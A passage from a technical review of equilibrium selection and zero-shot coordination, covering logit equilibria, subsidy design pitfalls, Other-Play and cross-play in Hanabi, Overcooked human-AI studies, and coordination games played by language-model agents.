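Another approach builds randomness into the agents' own behavior. In a logit quantal response equilibrium, each agent usually chooses better actions but sometimes makes mistakes, and costly mistakes are rarer. If firm 2 enters with probability *q* in the entry game with a subsidy of 1, firm 1 enters with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(2-3q)/\tau)}$$

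and firm 2 responds to *p* in the same way. The temperature *τ* sets how random the choices are. Machine-learning researchers get the same formula by rewarding agents for the entropy of their strategies, which they call entropy regularization.

Freihaut and Ramponi say that this guarantees a unique equilibrium. Their stag hunt example does have only one, because they assume a lot of randomness. In that game, each hunter gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare and 0 otherwise. With less randomness, at a temperature of 0.25 for both hunters, the game would have three equilibria, with each hunting stag about 3, 13 or nearly 100 percent of the time. *DICE* (2026), which presents a method for coordinating language models, includes a test game that goes from three such equilibria to one when the temperature rises past about 0.26.

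In the entry game with a subsidy of 1, the change comes at about 0.73:

| Temperature | Probabilities that firm 1 and firm 2 enter |
|---|---|
| 0 (Nash) | 100% and 0%; 0% and 100%; 67% and 67% |
| 0.3 | 99.8% and 3.5%; 3.5% and 99.8%; 62% and 62% |
| 1 | 57% and 57% |

At a temperature of 1, the prediction is unique, but it implies that both firms enter a third of the time. If nearly every town in the records has exactly one firm, the firms' choices cannot be that random, and at a temperature low enough to fit the records, all three equilibria exist again.

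The changed game may have several equilibria even if the observed game has only one. If a policy tripled all payoffs while the temperature stayed at 1, it would have the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/3, and the game would again have three equilibria. Choices alone reveal only the ratio of payoffs to temperature. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) addresses this by estimating rewards and temperature together in competitive games. To predict the effect of a subsidy in dollars, an analyst still has to know how many dollars a unit of inferred reward is worth.

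Zero-sum games avoid most of these problems because their logit equilibrium is unique at any positive temperature. *What game are we playing?* (2018) learns payoffs in such games with a logit equilibrium solver, and *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) also covers only zero-sum games. But the logit equilibrium is not a Nash equilibrium of the original game, a point *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) makes about regularization in general. It predicts behavior well only if the agents make mistakes in roughly the way the logit formula assumes.

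Some solvers start at a high temperature, where the equilibrium is unique, and lower it gradually. *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics* (2019) describes how logit equilibria change from uniform choice to Nash equilibria as the temperature falls. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 200 and 370, playing safe is the better choice against a partner who chooses at random, so these solvers reach the risk-dominant equilibrium. None of the groups in Cooper and Van Huyck's experiment settled on risk dominance.

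Real learners may also change how much they explore. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) simulates agents that begin at different outcomes, gradually explore more until they choose almost at random, and then explore less. In one of its games, they all end at the best outcome. The rewards stay the same throughout, so an analyst could not predict the move without knowing how exploration would change.

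### Tuning a policy against a simulation

A designer can use a simulation to search for the best tax, auction rule or payment, but the search may favor a policy because of how the solver selects equilibria. Suppose an official wants firm 2 to serve a town at the lowest cost, and tests subsidies with the simulated firms from earlier, which begin by entering half the time. With a subsidy of 0.9, the simulation ends with only firm 1 in the market, and with 1.1 it ends with only firm 2. The search would return a subsidy just above 1.

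The same two pure equilibria exist at both subsidies. The simulated firms race for the market from equal starting points, and a subsidy above 1 makes firm 2 faster. In a real town that firm 1 already serves, firm 2 would lose 0.9 by entering even with the subsidy of 1.1, so it would probably stay out and the subsidy would have no effect.

Random equilibrium selection causes a different error. Suppose a designer runs a solver once on each of 20 rules. Each rule has one equilibrium worth 10 and another worth 0, and the solver is equally likely to reach either. At least one rule will almost certainly score 10, and the designer will choose a rule that did. If real agents are also equally likely to reach either equilibrium, that rule is worth 5 on average, like all the others. Averaging many runs for each rule would remove this error, but it would not correct the error from a solver that always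 selects the same equilibrium, as in the subsidy example.

Some work on incentives assumes that multiple equilibria do not arise. For example, *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026) lets agents learn in ways the planner does not know, but assumes that they converge to "the equilibrium induced by the incentive". This is reasonable if each incentive leads to only one equilibrium, but the subsidy of 1.1 leads to more than one.

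A planner who can observe the real agents is in a better position. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), the planner learns the agents' preferences from their responses and adjusts the payments to bring the agents to the social optimum. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) applies a similar method to a nonlinear game. An official who tried the subsidy of 1.1 in a few towns would soon see that firm 1 was staying.

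A planner can also pay agents to move to a chosen equilibrium, which avoids having to predict the one they would have reached. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) does this for large populations whose rewards the planner does not know at first. It assumes that the agents learn well enough for their average regret to vanish over time. The planner pays them to explore, learns from the results, and guides them toward the target behavior. The excess cost per round, compared with payments that only keep the target stable, also shrinks toward zero.

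Experimenting on real agents can be expensive or hard to reverse. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) describes how a small change in a game can eliminate an equilibrium and leave only much worse ones. This happened to the street of shops when the tax reached 0.5. Before trying a policy, a designer can at least search for its worst equilibrium and rerun the simulation from the agents' current behavior. In the subsidy example, starting the simulation with firm 1 already serving the town would have revealed the error.

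## Acting with new partners when the rewards are known

An outside observer who expects the wrong equilibrium makes a bad forecast, but an agent that joins the game with the same expectation loses reward and usually lowers its partners' reward too. This can happen even if the agent knows the rewards exactly and they are the same for every player.

Suppose two players each pull one of ten levers, and both earn 1 if they pull the same lever and 0 otherwise. Two companies each train a pair of agents on this game, and each pair soon earns 1 every time. But if one pair has settled on lever 3 and the other on lever 7, an agent from one company will earn nothing with an agent from the other. If each company's lever is arbitrary, the chance of a match is one in ten. A better estimate of the rewards would not help, because matching on any of the ten levers gives the same reward.

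### Self-play and cross-play

Training an agent together with its own partner, or with copies of itself, is called self-play. The self-play score is the average reward that agents earn with the partners they trained with. The cross-play score is what they earn with partners from a separate training run. If *A* and *B* are two separately trained pairs and the subscripts show who takes which role, the cross-play score is

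$$\mathrm{XP}(A,B)=\tfrac12\big[J(A_1,B_2)+J(B_1,A_2)\big]$$

where *J* is the average reward. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, explain that a large gap between the two scores reveals that agents rely on arbitrary conventions. In the lever game the scores are 1 and, on average, 0.1.

Agents with a perfect self-play score can do worse with strangers than agents that never tried for the best outcome. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, give an example in which both players receive the amount shown:

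| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Play B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Play C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play leads both players to choose A or both to choose B. If each outcome occurs half the time, strangers earn 2 half the time and lose 2 otherwise, averaging 0. A player who chose C would have earned 1 with any partner.

Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, so self-play's success in Go or chess is poor evidence that it will work for cars sharing a road.

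### Other-Play and its symmetry argument

Suppose one of the ten levers pays only 0.9. Self-play will practically never settle on it, since the other nine pay more. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed a training method that does settle on the 0.9 lever.

The method uses symmetries, which are ways of relabeling a game that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping levers 3 and 7 is a symmetry because both pay 1. Swapping lever 3 with the 0.9 lever is not. If nothing in the game distinguishes lever 3 from lever 7, an agent has no reason to expect a stranger to have settled on one and not the other. Other-Play therefore trains each agent against a randomly relabeled version of its partner:

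$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\big]$$

Here *π* is the pair's joint strategy and *φ* is a symmetry drawn at random. If both agents plan to pull lever 3, they earn 1/9 on average, because relabeling makes the partner pull one of the nine equal levers at random. Relabeling doesn't affect the 0.9 lever, so they earn 0.9 by both pulling it, and they learn to do so. Hu and colleagues prove that when designers share no labels and all use Other-Play, none of them gains by switching to another training method.

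Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about color or number. The colors are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them separately for each agent during training. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method. Some agents also learned to predict whether their own cards were playable, which encouraged them to act on reliable information.

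| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard, with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

One standard agent used a certain color hint to mean "discard your first card", and another took the same hint to mean "play your second card", a conflict that does not show up in their self-play scores.

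Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. This is encouraging, but the test was small and used only one agent of each kind.

Other-Play can't help if nothing distinguishes the options. When all ten levers have a reward of 1, every strategy has an expected reward of 0.1 under its objective. Other-Play also requires a list of the game's symmetries, and *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) notes that finding them is computationally hard. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) presents a method for learning approximate symmetries instead, including some that go beyond relabeling.

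Relabeling also fails to remove some arbitrary conventions. One Other-Play agent used *every* color hint to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colors doesn't discourage that. Finally, the argument holds only if the partner reasons the same way. An Other-Play agent that joins a group whose members have always pulled lever 7 will pull the 0.9 lever and earn nothing.

More recently, Forkel and colleagues nearly closed the cross-play gap in two-player Hanabi without using symmetries. They took a standard learning algorithm and raised its entropy coefficient, which rewards unpredictable play during training, from 0.01 to 0.05. Cross-play scores rose from 15.45 to 24.45, while self-play scores barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48. With five players and a coefficient of 0.08, cross-play scores rose from 0.32 to 21.27. After training, the agents always take the action their policy gives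 the highest probability.

Forkel and colleagues prove that in an idealized version of the algorithm, enough entropy makes every training run end at the same strategy, though that strategy may be a bad one. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the gap closed only when the entropy coefficient was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well. In a small signaling game, the agents learned to give up for a reward of 1, even though a strategy free of arbitrary conventions would have earned 2.

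Most of these cross-play scores come from a single program run with different random seeds, but real partners would come from different engineering teams. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this matters by training Other-Play agents on Yokai with 22 variants of the code and keeping the 11 variants that produced competent players. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from other variants. Small differences in code therefore seem harmless, at least on Yokai when all the agents are trained with Other-Play.

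### Adding a little observed behavior

If the new partners already have a convention, the agent can look at what they do. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, add a small set *D* of recorded situations and actions to ordinary self-play. Each simulated agent learns to maximize

$$\text{its reward in simulation}\;+\;\lambda\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

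The second term favors strategies that would have produced the recorded action *a* in situation *s*, and *λ* sets the term's weight. The agent learns to play well through self-play, so the records only have to move it toward the right equilibrium. In the lever game, one record of a partner pulling lever 7 would be enough.

In the first experiment, ten simulated cars crossed a grid, earning 1 for reaching a goal and losing 5 for a collision. In separate training runs, the cars all ended up driving on the left or all on the right. Twenty observations, two for each car, were enough for a new car to learn which side to drive on. Copying the recorded actions without self-play did not produce a competent driver from so little data.

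The second experiment had many more conventions. A speaker told a listener which of three landmarks to approach, using any three of 20 symbols, which allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible languages. The new agent still earned high rewards after fairly few observations. Listeners that only copied recorded behavior did very badly with fewer than 1,024 observations.

The third was a stag hunt on a grid, where a plant gave a reward of 1 and catching a stag together gave each player 5. Ordinary self-play never found joint hunting. With a moderate number of observations of hunters, the new agents often learned to hunt, and they then received higher rewards than two agents trained together without the observations. The observations led training to an equilibrium it would otherwise have missed, rather than only helping it choose among equilibria it could already find.

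This result has some theoretical support. In games where following a convention becomes more attractive as more players follow it, Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that correcting the starting strategy with observed actions never makes best-response learning less likely to reach the observed equilibrium. The proof covers a simpler procedure than the one used in the experiments.

The method assumes that the partners are playing an equilibrium. If they are still learning or often make mistakes, training may produce a convention that nobody follows.

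### Training with human-like or varied partners

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, dropped the equilibrium assumption. They trained a model to imitate people, then trained an agent to score as high as possible when paired with that model. They tested this in a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for each soup they deliver. They used about 16 recorded games between people for each of five kitchens.

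Sixty people then played with one of three kinds of agent. In three kitchens, the agent trained with the human model did better than both agents trained without human data. In the other two, it did about as well as the better of them. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually kept to one direction and repeatedly bumped into people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model more readily followed a person's choice of route.

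Its advantage was smaller with real people than with simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people worked out the self-play agents' habits and adapted to them, which the simulated humans could not do.

Later researchers tried to avoid collecting human data by training agents with many different artificial partners. Fictitious co-play, a common method, uses partners from several self-play runs, including half-trained versions that stand in for weak players. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested a related method, and one agent trained with it scored higher with ordinary users than an expert human partner did.

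Training an agent with partners who follow varied conventions is not enough if a new partner has a different goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a cook who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes. An agent trained with varied partners who all pursued the game's official reward kept adding onions and ruined the soup. Inferring the partner's rewards could solve this problem, but it would not show which way the partner prefers to walk around the kitchen.

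### Results with human-like partners in 2025 and 2026

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) compare many of these approaches in Hanabi. They built simulated human players from 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games on a website whose users share many conventions. Other researchers get only 1,858 of the two-player games and 1,221 of the three-player games. The table shows average scores when playing with the simulated humans.

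| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to a human model, all games | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| Off-belief learning, no human data | 21.04 | – |
| Best response to a human model, public games only | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions in writing | 9.91 | 14.62 |
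| Copying the public games | 2.12 | 3.31 |

Off-belief learning trains agents to interpret a partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random. A hint then means only what it literally reveals, so the agents don't rely on a secret code that a new partner might not share. With two players, agents trained this way scored within two points of an agent trained on over 100,000 human games, and they beat the agent trained on only the public games. The agent trained on the full set still scored higher, which shows that knowing people's conventions helps.

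Agreeing with similar agents also seems to be much easier than agreeing with people. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, Other-Play agents with card prediction averaged 22.07 with one another, while the Other-Play agent in this table averaged 13.91 with a human-like partner in the two-player game. The comparison is rough because the agents come from different studies. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) points out that researchers rarely check whether cross-play rankings hold with real people, and describes a planned study with 100 participants that would.

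Human performance is also hard to use as a standard because it depends on the partner. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two agents trained with human data outscored Hanabi experts when both groups played with a wide range of unfamiliar partners. The experts did better than the agents when paired with other experts, with whom they presumably shared more conventions.

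Most Overcooked studies test new partners in kitchens the agent already knows. After a change in policy or environment, an agent may face a new game as well as new partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent on many computer-generated kitchens with partners from several training runs. They also had it predict what would happen next, which requires some idea of what the partner will do.

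Seventy-three people played with this agent and five others in two kitchens it had not trained in. It scored significantly higher than all the others, including four that had trained in those kitchens. Participants also rated it the most adaptable. This is good evidence that varied training can carry over to new people and new layouts at the same time, although every kitchen came from the same game.

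### Conventions among language-model agents

Language models have read about many human conventions, so they might agree more easily. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine simple games in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or leave it off. Bob sees only the light and guesses the animal, and they share a reward of 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Either "on means cat" or "on means dog" works perfectly if they both use it. Alice can also show Bob the animal for a deduction of 5, which leaves a certain reward of 5.

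Different models paired together scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on means cat", so it did well when paired with itself. In one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code but used one anyway, and GPT-5.2 decided that the opposite code was the natural one.

The models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from showing Bob the animal about 75 percent of the time to about 5 percent, and it switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw. Newer models were not consistently better. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to show the animal more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol showed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

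Labels that Other-Play treats as meaningless can affect language models' choices. This can help them coordinate, as when models that wrote programs for one game nearly always agreed on a code based on alphabetical order. But labels can also make models disagree. In a lever game where one lever paid slightly more and another was marked with a big red arrow, Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the better-paying lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the marked lever in all six runs. Translating a game can also reverse alphabetical order, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

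Hayler and colleagues then gave all the agents the same written rule to avoid any convention that they could swap for an equivalent one. In the cat and dog game, the agents now consistently gave up some reward to show the animal. The rule reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But in games where partners could have built a convention as they played, the rule made them too cautious to try.

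Groups of language models can also form conventions through repeated play. The usual experiment is a naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and earn points for choosing the same name. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), 16 agents choose among ten letters, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. This resembles the lever game, except that agents remember earlier meetings.

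*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that groups that reached agreement did so 2 to 28 times faster than a classic simulation, which took a median of 2,076 interactions. One model's agents failed to agree in one of three runs. In another run, all 24 agents had settled on one name when six committed agents began to insist on another. The whole group had switched after 162 interactions, although the rewards never changed. This shows that the same agents with the same incentives can hold either convention, but a single run of one model does not show how often six committed agents would be enough to cause a switch.

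### What each remedy costs

A system that has inferred rewards perfectly still needs a way to coordinate with its partners when it joins the game. Observing them is often the easiest. The records used to infer the rewards may already show their convention, in which case no more data are needed.

Those records are useful only if they come from the partners the system will meet, or from people who share their convention. They may also be out of date if the game or the group's members have changed. Complex games can require a lot of data. In two-player Hanabi, using all the games instead of only the public ones raised the score by about three points.

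A robust training method doesn't need records of the partners, but it can take a lot of computation. Forkel and colleagues report that training one two-player Hanabi agent on a single processor took over 40 hours with their high-entropy method and over 240 hours with off-belief learning. Zhang and colleagues needed about a day on a cluster to train the partners and another day to train the final agent. The agent may also give up some reward in every game to avoid relying on a convention, as when it chooses the 0.9 lever.

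Learning during play avoids that permanent loss, but early mistakes can lose many points. In the lever game with nine levers worth 1 point and one worth 0.9, two strangers who play repeatedly may swap levers forever if each copies the other's last choice after a mismatch. If each instead flips a coin to decide whether to copy or stay, each new attempt has a 50% chance of matching. Starting with random choices among the nine better levers, they lose about 1.8 points on average before they match. Always pulling the 0.9 lever loses 0.1 points a round, so learning is better if they play at least 18 rounds.

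For a single round, the 0.9 lever is far better. It is also better to avoid learning by trial and error when a mismatch is dangerous. For example, a driver who doesn't know which side of the road people use should watch the traffic before pulling out.
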